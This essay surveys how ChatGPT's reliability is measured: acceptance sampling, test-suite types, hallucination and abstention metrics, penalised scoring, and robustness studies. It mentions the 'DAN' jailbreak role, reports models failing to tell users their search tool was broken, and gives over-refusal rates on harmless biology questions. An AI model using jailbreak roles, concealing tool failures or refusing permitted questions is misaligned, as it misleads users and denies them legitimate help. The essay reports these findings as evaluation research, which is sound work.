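This test is hard for even a good service to pass. One that fails in only 1% of conversations, well within the limit, has about a 30% chance of completing 119 without a failure. A larger sample that allows some failures gives a fairer decision. Zhao gives the example of a campaign with an estimated failure rate of 1.8% and an upper confidence limit of 2.9%. The estimate is below 2.5% but the upper confidence limit is above it, so the company does not accept the chatbot, even though the results don't show that it is too unreliable.

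The calculation is easy to abuse. If a tester starts again after every failed campaign and reports only the clean one, a service with a true failure rate of 2.5% has about a 40% chance of passing within ten tries. The conversations also have to be sampled independently from real use. If all 119 come from four enthusiastic employees, or concern the same week's price change, they contain much less information than 119 independent conversations would.

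### Eight kinds of test suite

Few published tests of ChatGPT follow the acceptance procedure, and most are not designed to. They vary one factor and hold others fixed, and the choice of factor limits the claims the results can support.

| Kind of suite | What varies | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Reused exam and question sets | The question, within a fixed list | One model outscores another on this list. A failure rate for users needs a list that resembles their requests and is free of contamination |
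| Adversarial sets | The input, towards whatever breaks the service | A certain failure is possible |
| Generated perturbations (CheckList, metamorphic testing) | Wording, names, typos or layout, in ways with a known effect on the right answer | Performance does or does not hold up under these changes |
| Repeated runs | Only the random draws | The failure probability on these particular requests |
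| The same tests over months | The date, and with it the version | The service's behaviour has changed, for whatever reason |
| Expert audits of the live app | The question, and often the language or country | The share of seriously faulty answers on these topics at that time, in the experts' judgement |
| Trials with users | Whether people have the chatbot, usually by random assignment | People do better or worse at a task with its help |
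| Monitoring of real traffic | Whatever users happen to send | How often the failures that the monitor can detect occur in actual use |

Answer keys are scarce, but testers can do without them by generating altered versions of a question and comparing the answers. CheckList, a method published in 2020, includes tests in which the tester changes something irrelevant, such as a person's name, and checks that the answer stays the same. Metamorphic testing, an older and more general idea from software engineering, applies whenever the tester knows how two answers should be related, even without knowing either answer. For example, if a chatbot works out the import duty on three identical bicycles at a flat percentage rate, the duty on six should be double. If it isn't, the tester has found an error without looking up the tariff. A correct ratio doesn't prove the answers right, because both could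 be wrong by the same factor.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats repeated runs of a prompt as independent trials, like tosses of a biased coin, and projects the failure rate onto sustained use. This projection is sound for the prompts tested, but the tester also needs the profile to extend it to a user's whole working week.

Real traffic shows the mix of requests that users actually make, but a grader can seldom check the answers properly because there is no answer key and users report only the failures they notice. Exam sets can be graded cheaply and strictly, but their questions don't come from actual users. Audits and user trials do better on both realism and grading, but they cost far more per answer.

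### Cost and comparison

A critic may say that if reliability depends on the user, then every user needs separate tests, which no one can afford, and buyers lose the single score that let them compare products. Evidence from people who build with these models gives this objection some support. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in use or on trial. Reliability was the top development challenge. Yet three quarters of the teams used no formal benchmarks and relied on expert feedback or on A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare results. Good benchmarks for their work were scarce and hard to build. Individual ChatGPT subscribers are even less likely than these engineering teams to build their own tests.

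The expensive testing does not have to be repeated for each user, because HIP-LLM keeps test results separate from usage. One laboratory can measure and publish failure rates by category, and each group of users can weight them by its own usage, as in the GPT-4o example. Buyers can still compare products, and the comparison is more useful because it shows which product is better for legal summaries and which for spreadsheets. A general ranking is still useful for tracking progress.

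The weights can be approximate. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues simulated a system with a known reliability of 58.6%. With small samples, the simplest method they tried was off by 0.8 percentage points with the true profile and by 1.2 points with a profile containing errors of 20%. This is weak evidence because it comes from one simulated system, and errors in the profile would matter more for a model whose reliability varies as much between categories as GPT-4o's appears to. The categories also have to be narrow enough that a failure rate measured on one group's legal summaries applies to another's.

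Updates raise the cost of testing, because ChatGPT has had a new main model about every three months and each one puts earlier results in doubt. Zhao suggests light monitoring most of the time and a full round of testing only after a material change. This seems affordable for moderate claims. If an expert takes ten minutes to grade a conversation, 119 conversations take about 20 hours. But the 2,995 conversations needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% take about 500 hours, or roughly three months of full-time work, and the model may have been replaced by the time the expert finishes. For rare, serious failures, the critic is largely right about cost, at least where outsiders have to do the measuring. OpenAI has the traffic to measure failure rates by category and could publish them far more cheaply, but buyers would have to trust OpenAI's figures.

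## Correct answers, and declining to answer

ChatGPT can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or decline to answer or say that it does not know, which researchers call abstention. Accuracy measures only how many questions it answers correctly, so it does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions.

Suppose a nurse asks two chatbots the same 100 questions about drug doses, and each gets 60 right. Chatbot A declines the other 40, and chatbot B gives a wrong dose for each of them. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but the nurse has to look up only 40 doses with A and all 100 with B, because nothing distinguishes B's wrong answers from its right ones. A chatbot that declined every question would never be wrong, but it would be useless. A tester therefore has to report two of the three shares (correct, wrong and declined), and the third follows because they add up to 100%.

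Most published figures are called "hallucination rates", but testers calculate them in different ways. If a chatbot gets 60 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, it is wrong on 10% of all questions, 14% of those it tries to answer (10 of 70), and 25% of those it does not get right (10 of 40). Testers have published all three as hallucination rates. For long answers, some testers measure the share of statements that are false, and others measure the share of answers with at least one false statement.

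### 5,695 questions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*In ChatGPT We Trust?* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test of whether ChatGPT answers correctly and declines when no answer exists. The study took 5,695 questions from ten public datasets and sorted them into eight domains, such as law, medicine and recreation. The questions required a yes or no, a choice from a list, a phrase copied from a passage, or a free answer. The study sent them through the API to the March 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with the temperature at 1 and no system prompt, and averaged the results of five repeats. ChatGPT no longer offers either model, so the scores don't describe the current product, but the study's methodological problems still recur.

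On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-3.5 got 76.6% right and GPT-4 got 79.0%. Results were weaker in law and science than in recreation and technology. Law scores were below the average for each answer format, by 12 points for copied phrases, about 4 for free answers, 3 for yes/no questions and less than 2 for multiple choice.

The free-answer scores deserve little weight because of ROUGE-L, the formula that produced them. It finds the longest series of words that the answer and a reference answer share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, the answer m and the reference n, the usual score is

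F = 2L / (m + n)

One of the law questions was whether the victim of a domestic violence case in the United States can drop the charges. The reference answer is "No, the victim cannot drop the charges once a prosecutor is involved." An invented wrong answer, "Yes, the victim can drop the charges once a prosecutor is involved", shares ten words with it and scores 0.83. An invented right answer, "That decision belongs to the state, not to the person who was hurt", shares only the word "the", twice, and scores 0.16. Extra length also lowers the score. A 100-word answer that contained the whole reference would score 0.21, about what GPT-3.5 got on a set of long explanations taken from Reddit. Such scores are very weak evidence of whether an answer is true. The copied-phrase scores also count shared words, but this is less of a problem with short phrases. The law gap was smallest in the two formats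 with strict grading, so the evidence that ChatGPT was especially bad at law is weaker than the 12-point figure suggests.

To see what went wrong, Shen and colleagues read the answers to 100 randomly chosen questions. The most common failure was inventing facts, which happened in 6.8% of answers. GPT-3.5 had told them that the victim could drop the charges.

GPT-3.5 recognised 26.6% of 410 questions that the datasets label unanswerable as such, and GPT-4 recognised only 14.3%. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", ChatGPT named Mozart, although the composer is unknown.

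In 356 of the 410, however, "unanswerable" meant that the answer was missing from an accompanying paragraph, even if the model might have known it from elsewhere. For questions about a passage, the prompt told the model to answer in one word, add the position of that word in the text, and format both as Python lists. It did not mention that the answer might be missing. A model that followed these instructions exactly had to give an answer, so a newer model could score worse just because it follows instructions more closely. GPT-4 declined less often than GPT-3.5, whether or not the question was answerable. It wrongly declined 0.3% of the answerable questions, compared with 1.7% for GPT-3.5.

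The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Shen and colleagues also tried one that invited abstention. They told GPT-3.5 to return "None" with a reason if it could not answer from the context or its own knowledge. Recognition rose from 26.6% to 29.4%. The prompt still included the request for a one-word answer, so the model had conflicting instructions, but the gain was small.

The GPT-4 figure of 14.3% is also rough. A spending cap of $120 a month limited that part of the study to 1,000 randomly chosen questions, of which about 72 would have been unanswerable if the sample had the same mix as the full set. With so few, the margin of error extends from about 6% to 22%. GPT-4 probably declined less often than GPT-3.5, but the sample is too small to show by how much.

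Shen and colleagues found larger effects from role instructions, the lines in a system prompt that tell the model who it is. Calling GPT-3.5 "a bad assistant" didn't hurt its performance on most datasets, but telling it to give wrong answers and convince the user cut its CommonsenseQA score from 76.6% to 37.1%. Under "DAN" ("do anything now"), a role users shared to get past ChatGPT's restrictions, it recognised only 9.1% of unanswerable questions. They present this as a hidden side effect, although the DAN text forbids the model to say that it can't do something. A milder instruction to be helpful or decisive, for example in OpenAI's own hidden system prompt, might have a similar effect.

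They also found that one character could change an answer. GPT-3.5 correctly completed "birds carrying away fruit assists the tree" with "reproduce", but chose "conquer" when "assists" became "assist". At temperature 1 an answer can change with no edit at all, so a single pair of answers is weak evidence that the edit caused the change. Their larger set of deliberate attacks is better evidence.

### Fewer refusals, more plausible errors

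GPT-4's low rate of declining to answer fits a pattern that Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues documented in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in September 2024. They compared older and newer models from three families, including OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and data reformatting. They classified every response as correct, wrong or avoidant.

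Larger models trained with human feedback were more often correct. OODA Loop's *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense* reports that they also avoided far fewer questions, so a growing share of the responses that were not correct were wrong answers rather than non-answers. That share passed 60% in several of the refined models.

Whether this makes a model "less reliable" depends on what counts as a failure. For example, an old model might answer 40% of questions correctly, get 20% wrong and decline 40%, while a new one might answer 70% correctly, get 25% wrong and decline 5%. The new model's failure rate is lower if declining counts as a failure (30%, down from 60%), but higher if only wrong answers count (25%, up from 20%). A student looking for ideas may prefer the new model, and the nurse would prefer the old one.

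Users could tolerate more wrong answers if the errors came where people expect them. Zhou and colleagues found that the models did better on questions that people consider easy, but they found no level of difficulty at which either the models made no mistakes or people reliably caught them. When volunteers checked the answers, they accepted roughly 10% to 40% of the wrong ones as correct. Schellaert concludes in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that user supervision is not the solution, because people trust the models too much. That seems right for users who check answers unaided, but the volunteers' results are weaker evidence about users who look things up.

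The study only covers models up to GPT-4, so Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples from newer models, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to show that the problem had not gone away. The examples show that those models could still fail in the same ways, but not how often they did. The trend is also not inevitable, since OpenAI has since released at least one model that declines to answer more than half of a hard set of questions.

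### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) puts much of the blame for models' false statements on how models are graded. It argues that training produces these statements, and that the usual grading then discourages developers from removing them. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

They begin with facts that follow no pattern. They asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o without web search, made up a title for his doctoral dissertation. A model can learn the rules of spelling from examples, but no rule predicts a stranger's birthday, so a model that has not seen the date can only produce a plausible one.

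The proof compares making statements with judging them. Take a mixture in which half the statements are true and half are random errors. Any language model can act as a judge of these, by the rule that a statement is valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that

err ≥ 2 · err_judge − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_judge is the share of the mixture it misjudges. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are off at the threshold. For birthdays the middle term is tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, and δ is normally small after the first stage of training. A model that misjudges 20% of the mixture will therefore produce falsehoods at least about 40% of the time.

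In one special case, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The link between the two figures is the Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical idea that uses the share of things seen only once to estimate how much one has not seen at all.

This applies to a model that has only been trained to predict text. It does not make hallucination inevitable, because a program that always replies "I don't know" makes no false statements, and later training could in principle teach a model to say so at the right moments. Kalai and colleagues say grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If the model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns 0, so guessing never scores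 worse. On 100 questions that it has a 30% chance of getting right, a model that guesses gains 30 points on average and makes 70 false statements, which lose it no points. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. The tester picks a confidence threshold t and states in the instructions that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is then

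p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 50% a wrong answer costs 1 point, with 75% it costs 3, and with 90% it costs 9. At 75%, guessing on those 100 questions would earn 30 points and lose 210. Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the benchmarks that developers already compete on. In their view another specialised hallucination test would change little while the main exams went on rewarding guesses.

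### SimpleQA under two scoring rules

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, shows the effect clearly. It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single right answer, and a grading model marks every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's question writers looked for questions that its own models got wrong, so the error rates are far higher than in ordinary use. The table gives results that OpenAI published in 2024 and 2025, all without web search. It also shows what each model would score per 100 questions if each wrong answer lost 1 point or 3 points.

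| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score at −1 | Score at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 61% | 1% | −23 | −145 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 36% | 35% | −7 | −79 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 15 | −65 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats GPT-5 Thinking mini by two points, although it is wrong nearly three times as often. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5 Thinking scores well above the other four models. With a penalty of 3, it falls behind GPT-5 Thinking mini, which answers far fewer questions correctly but declines far more. At that penalty, all five models would have scored higher by declining every question. That comparison is a little unfair because the models weren't told about a penalty and might have declined more often if they had been.

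Google DeepMind's SimpleQA Verified (2025) cut the original test to 1,000 questions and corrected faulty answer keys. Another successor, AA-Omniscience, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, has 6,000 questions from 42 subjects. It subtracts a point for each wrong answer, as the proposed rule does when t is 50%. Only three models scored above zero at its launch. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on it but still drew complaints about how often it guessed.

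Such tests are harsher than daily use of ChatGPT because they run without web search, which the app has, and because they grade "I think it's 1987, but I'm not sure" the same way as a confident answer, although a careful reader would take the doubt as a reason to check.

### Objections to the exam theory

The penalty works only if a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. A model that assigns high confidence to its wrong answers will keep giving them however large the penalty is. Earlier research supports Kalai and colleagues on this point. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a survey instrument for rating chatbots, reviews that research and describes larger models as reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions. Open questions are harder because the model also has to generate the possible answers.

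Grading may also be only one of several causes of guessing, or not a cause at all. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about benchmarks but also attributes guessing to the human raters behind the reward model, who prefer confident answers. Changing how public benchmarks are scored would not remove that pressure. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best policy for a test-taker, but they do not measure how much of ChatGPT's guessing comes from grading. Measuring that would require training two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

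The same 2026 review cites a more pessimistic result, a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The proof defines hallucination as any mismatch between the model's output and the true answer, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever a true answer exists. The result therefore doesn't rule out a model that avoids false statements by declining to answer.

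Declining to answer also carries a commercial risk, because someone who gets "I don't know" to a third of their questions may switch to a competitor that guesses. OpenAI has to choose one default confidence threshold for more than a billion people, although a mistake matters more to someone checking a drug dose than to someone practising for a pub quiz. Letting users set the threshold would fit the idea that reliability depends on the user. An easy way to try this is to state the threshold in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests.

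OpenAI has done little to follow the advice in its own publicity. A year after the paper, OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* listed scores of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test. Neither score comes with the share of questions the model declined.

### With and without web search

OpenAI has tested its models under conditions closer to everyday use, running them on thousands of prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and using a grading model that could search the web. *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the results for the GPT-5 family. A system card is the safety and testing document that accompanies a model. The figures below come from second-hand reports and show the share of answers with at least one major factual error.

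| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 16.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.7% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.9% | 5.8% |

The left column comes from *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog essay citing the news site Mashable, and the right column comes from Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows*. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) confirms that 5.8% is GPT-5.2's rate with browsing, so the two figures above it are presumably browsing rates too.

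Search roughly halved the errors of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but it helped GPT-5.1 much less. Without search, GPT-5.1 made fewer errors than GPT-5, but with search it made more, so a customer who switched from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and always used search may have got more wrong answers than before. Even if only 5.8% of answers contain a major error, someone who asks ten unrelated questions has about a 45% chance of getting at least one such answer.

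Aigazine also gives the share of individual claims that were false, which was 1.1% for GPT-5, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2. These figures are consistent with the share of answers containing an error. If an answer makes seven claims and each has a 0.8% chance of being false, about 5.5% of answers will contain a false one. GPT-5.2 therefore has an error rate of 0.8%, 5.8% or 10.9%, depending on whether claims or answers are counted and whether search is on. The "40%" in Aigazine's headline also depends on the measure. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, answers with an error fell by 34% with search and by 14% without it, and false claims fell by 47%.

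Comparisons between companies are even worse. The article on Claude Opus 4.7 calls Anthropic's hallucination rates similar to OpenAI's, but it compares Anthropic's scores on its own honesty tests with OpenAI's error rates on imitated ChatGPT conversations. The article also includes a figure relevant to declining to answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 pushed back on questions with a false premise 77.2% of the time.

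### What is known about GPT-6

In 2026 OpenAI mostly published improvements over earlier models. It promised "significant improvements in factuality across the board" for GPT-5.5 Instant (The Verge, *OpenAI claims ChatGPT's new default model hallucinates way less*, 2026). When it updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August, it said that answers with a factual error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant (van Weelie, *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, 2026). A user would also want to know the actual error rates, since a 68% drop could be from 25% to 8% or from 2.5% to 0.8%.

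The best-known number for GPT-6 Astra is a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found from archived copies of the announcement that OpenAI changed the two rates to 2% and 9.4% within hours of publication, and later changed them back. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and set-up. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, objected that the system card does not give the number of test items. With 500 items, chance alone could put the measured rate about 1.8 percentage points above or below a true rate of 4.2%, and with 5,000 items, about 0.6 points.

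The 4.2% figure very likely measures how often Astra misrepresents its own capabilities, for example by promising to send a reminder when it has no means of sending one. OpenAI lists the figure under alignment, the heading for whether a model acts as its users and developers intend. The accompanying text describes a test in which Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its capabilities, which fits the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 (about 2.9). If so, the figure is useful, but it doesn't measure how often Astra gets a date or a dose wrong.

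OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the better source on factual errors. OpenAI took conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new models answer instead. It counted answers with any error and answers that repeated the flagged mistake. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, most noticeably when it had little time to reason. GPT-6 Luna, which free users got in October, and GPT-6 Sol also improved on their predecessors.

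OpenAI warns that hallucination rates in these conversations are much higher than in normal use. The way the conversations were selected may also make the newer models look better than they are. If a question is in the set because an old model failed on it, a new model can look better just by failing on different questions. A fair comparison would include questions that the old model got right. The hallucination chapter has no figure for typical conversations to compare with the 5.8% and 10.9% for GPT-5.2, so the direction of the trend since December 2025 is fairly clear, but its size is unknown.

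Abstention is even less well covered, though one simple test comes close to measuring it. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally need a web search, but with a broken search tool, and counted how often the final message failed to mention the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it about ten times as often as Astra. In a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly sixteen times as often as GPT-6 Sol. Luna, the model that most people use, improved much less, with GPT-5.6 Luna failing not quite three times as often as GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI ran these tests without the standard instructions that its products add to discourage this behaviour, so the app may do better.

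A model can also decline a harmless question because it misclassifies it as dangerous, even if it could answer correctly. GPT-6 Luna wrongly refused 4.2% of the harmless questions in OpenAI's biology test, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model it replaced, and 8.3% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. It was also safer than GPT-5.6 Luna on the dangerous questions. A student who asks an ordinary question about how a virus enters a cell is therefore somewhat more likely to be refused by GPT-6 Luna than by its predecessor. The test figures count only the model's own refusals, and the app's separate filters can add more.

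## Changed wording and unfamiliar input

SimpleQA tests a model on each question once, in tidy English. ChatGPT's users misspell words, paste in parts of emails and switch languages mid-sentence, so a model can do well on SimpleQA but answer their questions less accurately. Researchers had named two versions of this problem long before ChatGPT.

Adversarial robustness is how well a system performs on inputs that someone has altered to make it fail, without changing the right answer. Out-of-distribution robustness is how well it performs on inputs unlike its training data, for example when a program that learned from reviews of kettles has to judge reviews of hotels. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, give the standard formulas as goals for training a system. For a finished system, they become two error rates:

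adversarial error = E_(x,y) [ max_{|δ| ≤ ε} ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

out-of-distribution error = E_(e∼Q) E_(x,y)∼D_e [ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

f(x) is the system's answer to the input x, and y is the right answer. The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, δ is a change no larger than ε, and E is an average. The second formula averages over data sources e, such as hotel reviews or court rulings, drawn from some range Q.

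Adversarial error measures the worst case. If one of twenty possible typos in a question leads to a wrong answer, the question counts as a failure, although a user who makes one of the twenty at random has only a 5% chance of making that one. Nobody can try every alteration on ChatGPT, so testers mostly use fixed collections of altered text that caused errors in older models. These collections understate the worst case because nobody has searched for the alterations that cause errors in ChatGPT itself.

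A system can have good adversarial robustness but poor out-of-distribution robustness, or the reverse. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) compared the two in three open models and found no clear link in one, a negative link in another and a positive link in the third. Each result rests on a handful of data points, so I conclude only that nobody should infer one kind of robustness from the other.

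### Unfamiliar data when the training data are secret

OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's training data, so outsiders cannot check whether an input differs from it. Wang and colleagues chose two datasets released in 2022, because ChatGPT's training data reportedly ended in 2021. They concede that this is a stopgap. The datasets contain product reviews and medical diagnoses, and both were common online before 2022. Yang and colleagues later tested other models on the same two datasets and simply assumed that the datasets were unfamiliar to those models.

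The workaround is also temporary. The model behind chat-latest has a much later cutoff, so its training data may well include a dataset from 2022.

Testers can still write questions after the training cutoff, keep questions private, or generate fresh ones. These methods can show that a question is new to ChatGPT, but rarely that the kind of question is new. This limitation matters less to a customer than it sounds. If a model scores 95% on published exam questions and 70% on a firm's own invoices, the 25-point drop is a problem for the firm whatever the model was trained on.

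### The first robustness test of ChatGPT

Wang and colleagues tested the version of ChatGPT online on February 13, 2023. It had no API yet, so the tests were small. A team member in the United States ran all the ChatGPT experiments.

The researchers tested adversarial robustness with two existing collections. AdvGLUE takes standard language tasks and adds typos, distracting material such as a random web link, or changes written by hand. The researchers used five of its tasks, which ask whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE), and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). ANLI consists of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool the language models of the time, and the researchers used the hardest of its three rounds. They also had ChatGPT translate 30 AdvGLUE sentences into Chinese.

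The unfamiliar data were 331 reviews from the Indian online shop Flipkart and 100 records from DDXPlus, a collection of invented patients. For each patient, ChatGPT had to pick a diagnosis from a list of about fifty.

They compared ChatGPT with nine other models. Two were small classifiers, DeBERTa-L and BART-L, with about 400 million parameters each. Five were larger open models (GPT-J, Flan-T5, GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM), and two were earlier OpenAI models related to ChatGPT, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The first six rows of the table give error rates (lower is better), and the last two give F1 (higher is better). F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of a system's positive predictions that are correct and R is the share of actual positives it finds.

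| Test | Items | ChatGPT | Best other model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (error) | 148 | 39.9% | 40.5% (Flan-T5) | 50.0% |
| QQP (error) | 78 | 18.0% | 28.2% (text-davinci-002) | 50.0% |
| MNLI (error) | 121 | 32.2% | 44.6% (text-davinci-003) | 66.7% |
| QNLI (error) | 148 | 34.5% | 38.5% (text-davinci-003) | 50.0% |
| RTE (error) | 81 | 24.7% | 34.6% (text-davinci-003) | 50.0% |
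| ANLI (error) | 1,200 | 55.3% | 57.7% (BART-L) | 66.7% |
| Flipkart (F1) | 331 | 60.6 | 60.6 (DeBERTa-L) | 20.0 |
| DDXPlus (F1) | 100 | 20.2 | 19.6 (text-davinci-003) | 4.0 |

ChatGPT came first or tied for first on every test except translation, where it scored 26.3 against 30.6 for text-davinci-003 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Wang and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had a consistent advantage but was far from perfect, which seems right. Some of its leads were tiny, such as on SST-2, where it made 59 errors and Flan-T5 made 60. But no single rival came close on all the tests, which makes the overall lead believable.

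The study may not have measured robustness. It labels the figures in the first six rows "attack success rates", defined as the number of altered questions answered wrongly divided by the number of original questions answered correctly. The AdvGLUE figures instead match plain error rates on the altered text (for example, 59 of 148 is 39.9% and 14 of 78 is 18.0%). The study gives no scores for the same questions before alteration, so a reader cannot tell how many errors the alterations caused and how many may have occurred because the sentences were already hard.

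The Flipkart answer key has problems too. One example in the paper is a review that begins "worst product dont buy" and describes an appliance that smoked and burned out, but the key labels it positive. ChatGPT called it negative and was marked wrong. The F1 of 60.6 therefore partly reflects mistakes by customers or whoever labelled their reviews.

### How little 100 cases can tell

The DDXPlus result looks like a narrow win for ChatGPT, but 100 cases can't support one. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p measured on n independent cases is

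1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an accuracy of 60% on 100 cases, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 10 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 2,300 cases. F1 is not a simple share of correct answers, so the formula is only a rough guide to the DDXPlus score, but a gap of 0.6 on 100 patients is meaningless by any method. With about fifty possible diseases, each appears only about twice on average.

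Like most benchmarks, the test gave no credit for caution. "Cannot decide" was one of the options but was never the right answer. Wang and colleagues report that ChatGPT tended to offer suggestions and recommend further medical tests instead of giving a definite diagnosis. They consider this a strength, as a doctor might, although it can only have lowered the score.

### A sentiment product under attack

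Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance*, tested ChatGPT as a component in a product, a small system they built on the API to label reviews as positive, neutral or negative. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they measured accuracy before and after altering the text. They normally changed one word per review, in one of four ways: adding a typo, substituting a synonym, substituting a word that sounds the same, or replacing characters with ones that look the same but have different computer codes.

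| Alteration | Amazon product reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 80.6% |
| Typo | 76.4% | 61.3% |
| Synonym | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| Look-alike characters | 65.4% | 74.2% |
| Sound-alike word | 84.5% | 74.2% |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the system is robust to all four, though "a bit weaker" against synonyms. I don't see how the table supports that. Synonyms lower its score by 32 points on product reviews and 42 on film reviews, which would make it unacceptable to a customer who bought it to sort complaints.

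The losses may overstate the problem, though, because sentiment often depends on one word, and an automatic replacement can change what a review means. The paper does not report any check by human readers that the altered reviews kept their original sentiment.

The baselines are weak as well. Of the Amazon reviews, 89.9% are positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would have scored slightly higher than the ChatGPT system. The film-review figures cannot come from the 1,101 sentences the paper describes, because no whole number of correct answers out of 1,101 gives 61.3% or 38.7% to the four digits printed. All of them fit a sample of 31. In a sample that size, replacing words with sound-alikes would have reduced the number of correct answers by two. The synonym result is still large enough to be credible, since the system misclassified 13 of the 25 sentences it had previously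 classified correctly.

Adding several worked examples to the prompt slightly lowered accuracy on the Amazon reviews, but adding a single neutral or negative example seemed to raise it.

### The layout of the prompt

A tester can also alter the instruction instead of the review. PromptBench, a 2023 collection whose robustness tests are also called PromptRobust, does this with misspellings, synonyms and rephrasings. For example, an instruction to classify the "emotion" of a sentence might be changed to ask for its "sentiment".

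In a 2024 study, Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts that included a few worked examples, varying details such as capital letters, spaces and the colon after "Answer". On one task, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 percentage points between the best and worst layouts.

That number is the largest gap found for a fairly small open model from Meta on one task, though people often quote it as if it described chatbots in general. The same study tested GPT-3.5 on 53 tasks and found a median gap of about 6 points between its best and worst layouts. That is still enough to reverse many published rankings, where the leading models are often a point or two apart.

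### Reasoning or recall

Altered questions can also help show how a model reaches its answers. The GSM8K set of school mathematics problems has been public since 2021, so a model may have seen the answers in training. In October 2024, researchers at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 of these problems into templates that keep the story and the solution steps but leave blanks for the names and numbers. Filling in each template 50 times gives 5,000 problems that need the same reasoning as the originals but have different answers.

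A model should do equally well on every version if it works out the solution, but worse on the new ones if it remembers the original. Several small open models scored much lower on the new versions, while GPT-4o stayed at about 95%.

The researchers then added a sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. With additions like this, accuracy fell to about 63% for GPT-4o and about 77% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The Apple team concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and do not reason formally.

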